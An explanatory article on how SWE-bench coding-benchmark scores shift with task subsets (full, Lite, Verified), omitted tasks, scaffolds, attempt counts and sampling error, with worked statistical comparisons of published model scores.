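# Subset and variant changes in SWE-bench reporting

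## What does a SWE-bench score measure, and what must stay fixed for two scores to be compared?

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can repair real software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark with 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an "issue", a bug report or feature request filed on GitHub, where these projects keep their code, and a human programmer later resolved it. The AI system gets the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write its own repair. Its score is the percentage of problems it resolves.

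The best model in the 2023 paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of tasks. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The two scores are not directly comparable because both the tasks and the way models attempted them had changed. Claude 2 attempted the full set of tasks and wrote each answer in a single pass, from a prompt containing the issue and some retrieved files. The later score comes from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked selection of 500 tasks, and by then models worked as agents that run commands and test their own changes.

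Safety teams follow SWE-bench because a system that can do software engineering on its own can do many other things on its own. OpenAI adapted the benchmark for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that completing software tasks autonomously was a key part of the Medium risk level in the framework's Model Autonomy category, and that faulty tasks were making models look less capable than they were. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 but still described tracking and forecasting these capabilities as an important part of the framework. An error in the trend in scores therefore matters to people who set safety thresholds.

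### From issue to grade

The short task django-11099 shows the whole procedure. Django is a toolkit for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported a bug in two of its username checks. Both use a pattern that should allow only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The pattern ends in a dollar sign, which in Python matches either at the end of the text or just before a final line break, so a username ending in a line break gets through. Grosse suggested marking the beginning and end with `\A` and `\Z` instead. The human fix only replaced the dollar sign with `\Z` on two lines.

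The AI system receives Grosse's text and a snapshot of Django's code from just before the fix. It doesn't see the fix or the tests that will grade it. Anthropic has published a typical run of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on one such problem. The model looked through the folders, wrote and ran a small script that reproduced the bug, edited the source code, and ran the script again to check. It submitted after 12 steps, though many other successful runs took hundreds.

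The submission is a patch, a text file listing the lines to remove and the lines to add. The grader is the program and test environment used to check the patch. The official grader, documented in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, sets up a container (an isolated environment with the software versions the project needs), applies the patch, runs the tests and records the outcome.

A task counts as resolved only if the patched code passes every test in two groups, with no partial credit. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix is applied. For the Django task, such a test would give the validator a name ending in a line break and check that it is rejected. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass before and after the human fix, and they catch patches that break something else. Every task in the original benchmark has at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test, 40% have two or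 more, and a median of 51 further tests per task check existing behaviour.

The rule catches plausible patches that are wrong. In sphinx-8713, a task from a documentation generator, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained edited the right function, but its patch treated a certain setting as always on. The patch failed a test that runs with the setting off.

The hidden tests also reject some correct patches. In scikit-learn-14520, the issue is about a function that ignores one of its options, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording that the project's developers chose in a later discussion, which the agent cannot read. OpenAI called the task nearly impossible and had software developers screen the benchmark for others like it. The screening missed many faulty tasks. When OpenAI later audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, reviewers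 found material faults in 59.4% of them.

A patch can also pass the tests and still be poor code. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them the source. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so METR scaled the results to that baseline. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate for the AI-written changes was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as human contributors usually do, so the result does not show the most they could achieve. A constant gap would not distort the trend in scores. METR found some evidence that the gap is widening by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5, and the effect was smaller and statistically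 insignificant when the sample included only record-setting models.

The resolve rate is only the share of tasks in the set for which the submitted code change passes all the grading tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimate that about 90% of Verified tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half come from Django.

If a patch does not apply, a container does not start or a run times out, the task gets no test result. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* counts these cases as errors and keeps them in the total, so a broken test machine lowers the score just as a bad patch does. Some evaluators respond by dropping tasks that do not run reliably on their machines, which removes those tasks from both the numerator and the denominator.

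### Five choices behind one number

A SWE-bench score measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model prompts, tools and a loop of actions. Many sources call this software a harness. Anthropic uses "agent" for the model and scaffold together, and warns that scores can vary significantly between scaffolds even when the model is the same.

A score also depends on how many attempts the system makes at each task. In a single attempt, or pass@1, the agent produces one solution per task and submits it; careful evaluators average the score over repeated runs. In parallel sampling with selection, the system generates several candidate solutions and uses a rule to choose which one to submit, such as the one that passes the most tests the system can run for itself. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of tasks that at least one of *k* attempts solves, whether or not the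 system could tell which attempt was right.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard estimate of coverage. Run the agent *m* times on each of *N* tasks, and let $c_i$ be the number of successes on task *i*. If someone draws *k* of the *m* runs at random, the chance that all of them are failures is

$$q_i = \frac{\binom{m-c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

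Coverage is one minus the average of these chances over all the tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{q_1+q_2+\dots+q_N}{N}$$

A task that the agent solves in 3 runs out of 10 contributes 0.30 to pass@1. For *k* = 5, the chance that all five sampled runs fail is only 21/252, so the same task contributes 0.92 to pass@5. Over the whole of Verified, one agent in the study had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%, with no change to the model or the scaffold. Actually fixing 52.9% of the tasks would require picking a correct patch from the five candidates whenever there is one. Coverage is therefore an upper limit for any selection rule that works on the same candidates.

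A published score is the joint result of five choices:

| Choice | Settings in published results |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, since providers update models under an unchanged name |
| Task set | Full (2,294), Lite (300), Verified (500), or the separate SWE-bench Pro |
| Excluded tasks | None; 11 of Verified's 500 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet; 23 for GPT-5 |
| Attempts | One; an average over repeated single attempts; one selected from several |
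| Scaffold with grader | A shared minimal scaffold or a developer's own; grader version, time and token limits |

A trend line about models needs like-for-like comparisons, in which the task set, number of attempts, scaffold and grader stay the same and only the model differs. If two of these five change between one point and the next, the difference in score combines two effects, and the scores alone cannot separate them. Leaving out 23 tasks counts as a change to the task set. The metric's definition can stay the same even when the tasks change. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, for instance, defines its resolve rate by the same two groups of tests but applies it to a different collection of tasks.

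Outsiders often cannot tell which choices produced a score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. One report used the official scaffold, whose version label had since changed, and the other used a custom scaffold. They spent an afternoon with both reports and still could not decide which score to cite.

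Even scores from the same evaluator can stop being comparable when the setup changes. For *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, blocks network access, caps the tokens a model may use, and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together. Scores rose significantly, so Epoch AI re-ran key models and took the older results off its default graph. SWE-bench's own leaderboard has a view in which every model is run in the same bare scaffold, with a command line and no other tools. The leaderboard's maintainers caution that results from versions 1 and 2 of that scaffold are not necessarily comparable.

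Even a fixed scaffold can favor some models over others, because developers tune their models to particular tools. Brand and Denain saw some models fail tasks in their runs because the models could not call the tools provided. For a safety assessment, the best scaffold anyone can build may be more relevant, as OpenAI argued when it urged evaluators to allow for outside improvements to a model. It is reasonable to measure performance this way, but the results track the progress of whole systems, and a chart of them should be labeled accordingly.

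### How large a gap can chance produce?

Suppose all five choices are known. The score still carries sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks. When each task is simply passed or failed, the standard error of a resolve rate *p* on *n* tasks is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 75% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.019, or about 1.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from roughly 71% to 79%. At the same score, the standard error would be 2.5 points on the 300 tasks of Lite and 0.9 points on the full 2,294.

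These figures assume that tasks are independent, but nearly half of the benchmark's tasks share one codebase. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the estimated error on one reading-comprehension test. The increase may be smaller for SWE-bench, but 1.9 is more likely too low than too high.

If two models' scores come from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two scores near 75%, that is 2.7 points, so the gap must be at least about 5.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

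If both models took the same tasks, an analyst can do better by comparing them task by task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers the analogy of two students. If one scores 50% on this year's exam and the other 60% on last year's, last year's questions may just have been easier. On the same exam that explanation is gone, and the same ten points count for more. In symbols, where *A* and *B* are the two models' results on a task,

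$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail the same tasks, and it shrinks the error. On Verified, Wang found that the paired error of a difference is usually about the size of the error of one score, so near 75% the threshold drops from 5.4 points to about 3.8. Only tasks that one model solves and the other fails contribute to the difference. If the first model solves 52 tasks that the second fails, and the second solves 42 that the first fails, the first leads by 10 tasks out of 500, or 2 points. The paired standard error is 1.9 points, so that lead could easily be luck.

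Some of the chance variation in a score comes from the agent behaving differently from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on Verified, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its output, did not eliminate the variation. The formula above already includes this variation for a single run, so adding it again would count it twice. Averaging over repeated runs reduces it but does not reduce the error from the choice of tasks. Averaging can help a lot when the models are closely related. In one comparison of two training runs from the same starting point, Wang averaged each task's results over five successive checkpoints, and the difference rose from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

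A paired test needs task-by-task results on a shared list of tasks, which published trend lines rarely include. Without them, only an unpaired test is possible. OpenAI reports that the best Verified score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. With 500 tasks behind each score, the standard error of their difference is 2.6 points, so a difference must exceed 5.1 points to be significant at the 95% level. The six-point rise does, but it would not if a change of scaffold or task list accounted for one point of it.

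## How do full, Lite and Verified differ, and how far does the same system's score move between them?

OpenAI reported in August 2024 that GPT-4o, using the open-source scaffold Agentless, resolved 16% of the tasks in the full benchmark and 33.2% of those in Verified. This 17-point gap for the same model and scaffold is nearly three times the rise in the best Verified score over the six months before February 2026. OpenAI ran each scaffold on Verified only once, but with 500 tasks the standard error is about 2 points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

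### How each set was made

Jimenez and colleagues built the full set with automatic filters. They collected 93,139 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 12 Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that had been accepted, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each human fix, and dropped candidates if the software would not install or if no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function that the fix introduced, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the pull requests collected, and 850 of the tasks came from Django.

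These checks did not catch tasks like scikit-learn-14520, whose hidden test requires wording that isn't in the issue. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), on its coding agent Devin, describes another such task, django-16983, whose test checks for an exact error message. Devin solved it only in a side experiment where Cognition supplied the test.

The benchmark's makers released Lite in March 2024 to make evaluation cheaper. According to SWE-bench's page on Lite, they removed every task whose issue has fewer than 40 words, contains an image or an outside link, or refers to another issue, another pull request or a particular saved version of the code. They also removed tasks where the human fix touches more than one file, creates or deletes a file, or has more than three separate blocks of edits. To exclude cases like django-16983, they removed tasks whose tests check error messages.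 They then sampled 300 of the remaining tasks, which cover 11 of the 12 projects. They recommend that people with limited computing power report Lite scores instead of full ones.

The makers also write that this selection preserves the difficulty spectrum of the original, but OpenAI has better evidence for its view that Lite is a deliberately easier set. By its annotators' estimates, 22.2% of the tasks in the full benchmark would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, against fewer than 10% of the tasks in Lite. This difference is expected from the filter rules, since the average human fix in the full set edits 1.7 files and Lite allows only one. Brand and Denain found that in Verified, fixes in the under-15-minute category change 5 lines on average and those in the one-to-four-hour category change 50, so a cap on fix size mostly removes slow tasks.

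To create Verified, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers who knew Python and had passed a test built from 50 tasks that its own engineers had labelled. Three developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks randomly sampled from the full set. They graded each task from 0 to 3 on both how badly the issue under-specifies the problem and how likely the FAIL_TO_PASS tests are to reject a valid solution. A grade of 2 or 3 on either meant the task should be removed.

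A task from sympy, a computer algebra system, got the best possible grade on both criteria. The issue describes a crash in the function kernS on a certain expression, and the test checks that the function now handles that expression.

OpenAI used the harshest of the three developers' grades, so a single objection was enough to remove a task. The developers faulted the issue text in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%. Together with other problems, these faults removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI describes the filter as probably overzealous, but accepted this to have more confidence in the remaining tasks.

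About 539 tasks remained, so OpenAI had to remove only about 39 more to reach 500. It kept as many as possible of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour and picked the rest at random. Because it removed so few tasks, this preference for harder tasks raised the share of long tasks only slightly, from about 8.3% to 9.0% (45 of 500).

The screening had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. The sample of 1,699 tasks contained about 377 long ones. If OpenAI kept every long task that passed the screening, only 12% of the long tasks passed, compared with 37% of the shorter ones. Bigger changes tend to involve more design decisions that are not specified in the issue, which may be why reviewers objected to long tasks so often.

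*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted only 93 tasks in both Lite and Verified, which is 31% of Lite and 19% of Verified. This overlap gives a rough check on Lite's quality. The random sample of 1,699 tasks that people screened for Verified should have included about 222 of Lite's 300. If it did, 42% of those reached Verified, compared with 29% of the whole sample. Lite's automatic rules seem to remove some unfair tasks, but more than half of Lite's tasks would probably fail the human screening.

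### The same systems on more than one set

Jimenez and colleagues ran several models on both full and Lite with the single-pass retrieval setup that produced Claude 2's original score. Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, give Lite and Verified scores for leaderboard entries up to July 2025. When Verified came out, the maintainers added older entries to its leaderboard under their original dates, so some systems that predate Verified have a score on it. For some models with two entries, Martinez and Franch give only the median and the maximum, but the lower score can be calculated from those. The table also includes SWE-agent, a scaffold from Princeton that gives a model special tools for viewing and editing files. Its score on the full set comes from SWE-bench's news page.

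| System | Full (%) | Lite (%) | Verified (%) | Lite vs full | Verified vs full | Verified vs Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, Claude 2 | 1.96 | 3.00 | 4.4 | ×1.53 (+1.0) | ×2.24 (+2.4) | ×1.47 (+1.4) |
| Retrieval, GPT-4 | 1.31 | 2.67 | 2.8 | ×2.04 (+1.4) | ×2.14 (+1.5) | ×1.05 (+0.1) |
| Retrieval, Claude 3 Opus | 3.79 | 4.33 | 7.0 | ×1.14 (+0.5) | ×1.85 (+3.2) | ×1.62 (+2.7) |
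| SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus | – | 11.67 | 18.2 | – | – | ×1.56 (+6.5) |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 | 12.47 | – | 22.4 | – | ×1.80 (+9.9) | – |
| Agentless, GPT-4o | 16 | – | 33.2 | – | ×2.08 (+17.2) | – |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 56.67 | 66.6 | – | – | ×1.18 (+9.9) |

Every system scores higher on Lite than on full, and higher still on Verified. But the individual ratios in the first three rows are unreliable because they rest on very few solved tasks. Claude 2's 3% on Lite is 9 tasks out of 300. Two models that Jimenez and colleagues trained both scored 0.70% on full, but scored 1.33% and 1.00% on Lite, a difference of one task. If the retrieval system with Claude 3 Opus had solved three more Lite tasks, its ratio would have been 1.41 instead of 1.14.

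The evidence for a jump from full to Verified is stronger, even for the weak systems. Claude 2 solved 45 of the 2,294 original tasks, so a random 500 tasks should include about 10 of its successes, but it solved 22 on Verified.

The ratio of a system's Verified score to its Lite score shrinks as systems get stronger, from about 1.5 for most of the early entries to under 1.2 for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet in 2025. Over the same range, the gap between the two scores grows from one or two points to about ten. Therefore, neither multiplying by a constant nor adding one would correct the scores of every system accurately.

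The gap is larger when whole leaderboards are compared. By July 2025 the median entry scored 31.5% on Lite and 46.9% on Verified. Martinez and Franch suggest that the human filtering may explain the difference. It probably explains some of it, but the two leaderboards also had different entrants. Only 22 of the 80 approaches in the study appear on both, and companies submitted 66% of the Verified entries but 41% of the Lite entries. Verified also received most of the later submissions, which used newer models. The ten-point gap for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet is a better guide to how much the change of tasks affected scores in 2025.

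### Easier tasks or fairer ones?

Verified has fewer long tasks than the full benchmark, so some of GPT-4o's improvement could come from an easier mix. OpenAI tested this by sorting the tasks into bands by estimated working time. If a new set only has more quick tasks, the solve rate within each band should stay the same while the total rises. OpenAI saw roughly that pattern between full and Lite. Between full and Verified, the solve rate rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which have the most tasks. OpenAI concluded that the screening had removed impossible tasks from every band, rather than difficult ones.

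The argument amounts to splitting the rise in two. Let $w_b$ be the share of tasks in band *b* and $r_b$ the rate at which the agent solves them, with *F* for full and *V* for Verified. Then

$$S_V-S_F=\sum_b (w_b^V-w_b^F)\,r_b^F+\sum_b w_b^V\,(r_b^V-r_b^F)$$

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the improvement within bands.

Splitting the tasks into two bands, above and below an hour, gives a rough upper limit on the first sum. The share of long tasks falls from 22.2% to 9.0%. This shift has the largest effect if GPT-4o solved no long tasks. It would then have needed to solve 20.6% of the shorter ones to reach 16% overall, and at the same rate it would score 18.7% on the mix of tasks in Verified. So the loss of long tasks explains at most 2.7 of the 17.2 points.

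Splitting tasks into only two bands, under and over an hour, is crude because the mix of tasks under an hour may also have changed. In Verified, 196 tasks (39.2%) take under 15 minutes to fix. If the full set had only half that share, and GPT-4o solved these tasks three times as often as those taking 15 minutes to an hour and still solved none of the longer ones, the effect of the mix would rise to about 7 points. Even under these fairly pessimistic assumptions, the mix would explain a large share of the gap but less than half of it.

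Verified also has a different mix of projects, with Django making up nearly half of its tasks, compared with 37% of the full set. Django tasks were somewhat easier for early models. When Jimenez and colleagues told Claude 2 which files to edit, it solved 6.15% of Django tasks and 4.80% of all tasks. Raising Django's share to half would have lifted the overall figure only to about 5.1%.

Most of the rise therefore happened within bands, as OpenAI said. The rejected tasks were much harder for GPT-4o, but a fair number were solvable, which fits OpenAI's remark about an overzealous filter. To score 33.2% on the kind of task that passes the screening and 16% overall, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the kind that fails. If every rejected task had been impossible, its Verified score would have been more than three times its full score, or about 50%.

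The argument's weak point is that the bands are imprecise. Brand and Denain note that when METR had engineers do four of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, the work took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The screening could therefore have removed the harder tasks within each band, which would have raised the solve rate even if none of those tasks were impossible. This is a serious possibility because long tasks were a third as likely as short ones to pass the screening.

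The time estimates do partly track difficulty, however. Liu and colleagues found that the ten best agents on Verified all solved 285 tasks and all failed 51. Annotators had put 49% of the first group in the under-15-minute band, but only 14% of the second. Some of the rise within bands probably comes from differences in difficulty that the bands don't capture, and the rest comes from fairer tasks. OpenAI released its annotations for every task it reviewed, so a researcher could estimate the split by comparing kept and rejected tasks with human fixes of similar size.

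### Early headline numbers

As of 5 August 2024, the best agents had scored 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on Lite, according to OpenAI. The Lite score is 2.15 times the full-benchmark score, a higher ratio than any retrieval system shows between the same two sets. The 23-point gap cannot be used to measure how much easier Lite is, because the two scores may well belong to different systems and Lite attracted more teams. In July 2026 Liu and colleagues found task-level results for 84 submissions on Lite and 24 on full, and the best of many entries tends to beat the best of a few.

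Later in 2024, attention moved to Verified, which OpenAI had presented as a replacement for the full set and Lite. According to Martinez and Franch (2026), Verified had caught up with Lite by mid-November 2024, with 41 entries each. Lite received few new entries after February 2025, and by early 2026 their count was 133 for Verified and 79 for Lite.

In March 2024, Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* compared Devin's score of 13.86% with a previous best of 1.96%. The earlier score was Claude 2's on all 2,294 tasks, whereas Devin attempted 570 of them, a quarter of the set, and solved 79. Cognition used a subset to save time and chose it at random. Jimenez and colleagues had done the same with GPT-4 because they could not afford to run it on the full set.

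A random subset is much less of a problem than a filtered one, because random selection doesn't systematically raise or lower scores. Jimenez and colleagues checked this on a random quarter of SWE-bench. Claude 2 with retrieval scored 2.27% on the quarter and 1.96% on the full set. When given the files to edit, it scored 4.01% on the quarter and 4.80% on the full set.

What a random subset does add is sampling error. For an estimate of the score on all *N* tasks from a random *n* of them, the standard error is

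$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

The last factor reduces the error because the agent has already attempted part of the full benchmark. For Devin the error is 1.25 points, so its score on the full benchmark would probably have been between 11.4% and 16.3%. Its lead over Claude 2 is far too large to be due to chance, although Devin was an agent that could run code and Claude 2 answered in one pass.

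The Decoder reported that SWE-agent, the next competitor, scored 12.29% on the test set, nearly matching Devin's 13.86%. SWE-agent's score is well inside Devin's interval, so the two scores do not show which system was better.

### Can one factor convert the scores?

GPT-4o's Verified score is about 2.08 times its full score, but this ratio does not hold for stronger systems. Liu and colleagues report a best score of 52.6% on the full set, which would convert to 109% on Verified. Claude Opus 5 has 97% on Vals AI's archived *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (2026), which would convert to 47% on the full set, less than an older system had already achieved. Adding a fixed 17 points to full scores is no better, since it would put Claude 2 at 19% on Verified instead of 4.4%.

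Odds work better than percentages for comparing scores on Lite and Verified. The odds of success are the number of tasks solved for each task not solved, so a score of 60% means odds of 1.5. For four of the five systems in the table with scores on both Lite and Verified, the odds on Verified are between 1.5 and 1.7 times the odds on Lite. These four range from Claude 2, which scores 3% on Lite, to SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scores 57%. The exception is GPT-4 with retrieval, whose odds are nearly the same on both, but it solved only 8 tasks on Lite.

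Linking means estimating how scores on two task sets relate, using systems measured on both. The relation between full and Verified varies more by system, with the odds of solving a task on Verified 1.9 to 2.6 times those on full. Some of that spread is chance, and some reflects real differences in which tasks each system can solve. The scaffold also has to be the same on both sets. Brand and Denain point out that GPT-4o scored only 23% on Verified with SWE-agent, and comparing that with Agentless's 16% on full would make the two sets look much closer than they are.

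Despite those limits, the relationship between full and Verified scores can give a useful range. Devin's 13.86% would correspond to between 23% and 30% on Verified, before allowing for the sampling error from its random subset. The best full score, 52.6%, would correspond to between 68% and 74%, which is possible.

The second conversion is much less reliable than the first. None of the five systems it is based on scored above 16% on full, and there is good reason to expect the relation to change at higher scores. If some tasks in the full set are impossible and the screening removed most of them, an agent can approach 100% on Verified while its full score levels off well below that, and the ratio of the odds would keep growing. The conversion gives reasonable ranges for systems from 2023 and 2024, but it cannot turn a score of 97% on Verified into a score on full.

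## What happens to a score when tasks that will not run are left out?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the other 23 in a footnote and explains that they did not work on the company's machines. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI had repaired its setup, and GPT-5 scored 72.8% on all 500 tasks.

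A two-point difference is small compared with the 17 points GPT-4o gained between the full benchmark and Verified. But the best published scores in August 2025 were less than a point apart, so leaving out 23 tasks was enough to change which model came first.

### Why some tasks don't run

An evaluator can find faulty tasks before testing any model by submitting each task's human fix to the grader. The human fix should always pass the task's tests, so if it fails, something is wrong with the machine or the tests, and a model that wrote the same fix would get no credit. SWE-bench's official grader has a setting for this check, in which the human fixes are called "gold" patches.

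Epoch AI describes two typical reasons that a task will not run. Some tests need network access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating. In other tasks, the old version of the project is incompatible with the specified versions of other software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* adds that some tests in the original benchmark could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version.

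A task can also work only some of the time. OpenAI describes its 23 tasks in one place as problems that "could not run" and in another as problems whose solutions "did not reliably pass". The second description would include tasks with flaky tests, which a correct patch can pass on one run and fail on the next.

Three evaluators ended up with three different task sets:

- OpenAI used 477 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) calls them a "fixed subset" that the company had validated on its own infrastructure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, lists the same 23 omissions.
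- Anthropic used 489 for some of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet results in February 2025. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red* reprints the announcement, which names the 11 tasks whose human fixes failed on Anthropic's machines.
- Epoch AI uses 484, and has amended the list of tests for one of those.

Both companies later went back to the complete set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, published on 22 May 2025, gave the new models' scores on all 500 tasks. OpenAI followed on 15 September 2025 with *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, which explains that the company had fixed the problem that kept some tasks from running.

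The two companies' lists share only four tasks: two from the astronomy library astropy, one from Django and one from the plotting library matplotlib. Two random lists of these lengths would share about half a task on average, so the four probably have a fault that shows up on many machines. The other failures look specific to one company's setup, because the human fixes for the other 19 tasks on OpenAI's list passed at Anthropic, and seven of the 11 tasks that failed at Anthropic were among the 477 that OpenAI had validated.

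### How far can the omitted tasks move a score?

The missing tasks limit what anyone can know about the full score, but the limits are easy to calculate. Suppose the full set has *N* tasks and the evaluator ran *n* of them, with a score of *s*. The system solved *sn* tasks. It might have solved none of the missing *N* − *n* tasks, or all of them, so its score *S* on the full set must lie in the range

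$$\frac{sn}{N}\;\le\; S\;\le\;\frac{sn+N-n}{N}$$

GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on 477 tasks, equivalent to solving 260.4 of them. Counting the 23 omitted tasks as failures lowers the score to 52.1% of 500, while counting them as solved raises it to 56.7%. OpenAI published the lower figure next to the main one and called it conservative. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 tasks, and the same calculation gives a range of 71.5% to 76.1%.

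No whole number of tasks out of 477 rounds to 54.6% or 74.9%, so OpenAI presumably averaged each score over several runs, which would explain the fractional task counts.

| Model | Tasks run | Score on those tasks (%) | Possible score on all 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 477 | 54.6 | 52.1–56.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 63.7 | 62.3–64.5 |
| o3 | 477 | 69.1 | 65.9–70.5 |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9 | 71.5–76.1 |

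None of these ranges overlap, so the omitted tasks could not have changed the order of the four models. The scaffolds and prompts also differed, and the ranges do not account for that.

The width of the range depends only on how many tasks are missing. It is 4.6 points for OpenAI's list, 3.2 for Epoch AI's and 2.2 for Anthropic's. Where the full score falls within the range depends on how well the system does on the missing tasks. If it solves a share *r* of them, then

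$$S-s=\frac{N-n}{N}\,(r-s)$$

Leaving out tasks that will not run does not change the score if the system would have solved them at its usual rate, but the published score is too high if the system would have done worse on them.

The possible error also becomes lopsided as models improve, because failing all the missing tasks would lower a high score more than passing them all would raise it. GPT-4.1's full score could have been anywhere from 2.5 points below the published one to 2.1 points above it, while GPT-5's could have been anywhere from 3.4 points below to 1.2 above.

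Using the same list of tasks each time has little effect on the trend in one company's scores. Even if no model could solve any of the 23 omitted tasks, a rise of 20 points on OpenAI's 477 tasks would be a rise of 19.1 points on all 500. The errors are more serious when a company changes its list partway through a series, or when a chart puts scores from several companies on one line.

### Omitted or counted as failures

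Anthropic treated its 11 faulty tasks in two ways in the same announcement. It counted them as failures in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's main single-attempt score, to match the official leaderboard, and this gives 62.3%. It left them out of a second score, 70.3% on 489 tasks, for which the system chose among several parallel attempts.

Those two scores differ by 8.0 points. Anthropic also reported a single-attempt score of 63.7% on the 489 tasks, which reduces the difference to 6.6 points. The other 1.4 points come from leaving out the tasks that would not run. A reader who compared the two main scores on a chart would overestimate the gain from the extra attempts by about a fifth.

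How Anthropic scored tasks that would not run also affects comparisons with models it tested after fixing its machines. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on all 500 tasks in May 2025, 10.4 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 62.3%. But only the newer model could get credit for the 11 tasks that had been faulty. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved all 11 on working machines, the real improvement was 8.2 points. Anthropic also dropped a planning tool that the older model had used, so the two tests differed in more than the tasks.

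OpenAI's repair could have the opposite effect on its series. OpenAI had been omitting its faulty tasks, so if those tasks were harder than average, restoring them would lower the scores of new models relative to old ones and tend to hide progress. Counting faulty tasks as failures and later fixing them tends to exaggerate progress instead.

### GPT-5's second score

In September, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for programming in its Codex coding tool. OpenAI also published a new score for GPT-5 to show the improvement. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* reports 72.8% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and 74.5% for GPT-5-Codex.

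This is a rough natural experiment, because the model's name and reasoning effort were the same as in August but the task set had grown by 23. A score of 72.8% on 500 tasks means 364 solved. GPT-5 had solved 357.3 of the first 477, so if nothing else had changed, it solved about 7 of the 23 restored tasks, or 29%, compared with 75% of the others.

That is a very large difference. If OpenAI's 23 faulty tasks had been a random sample of Verified, GPT-5 should have solved about 17 of them, give or take two. Either those tasks were unusually hard for GPT-5, or something other than the task list had changed.

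OpenAI must have altered its test machines to get the missing tasks running, which could have affected results on the other 477. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that machine configuration can change scores on coding benchmarks by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

The prompt or scaffold may also have differed. In August, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly. It did not say whether it used the same prompt in September, or whether it ran the model in the Codex scaffold it was promoting in that release. Some of the restored tasks may also have remained unreliable, and a test that sometimes rejects correct patches would lower even a perfect agent's average score.

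The estimate of 7 tasks is very sensitive to any of these changes, because one point on the 477 older tasks is worth 4.8 tasks:

| GPT-5's score in September on the original 477 (%) | Restored tasks solved, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| 76.3 | 0 |
| 74.9 (as in August) | 7 |
| 73.9 | 11 or 12 |
| 72.8 | 17 |

In the last row, GPT-5 does equally well on the original and the restored tasks, and other changes cause the whole drop from 74.9% to 72.8%. Its score on the original tasks would have to fall by only 2.1 points.

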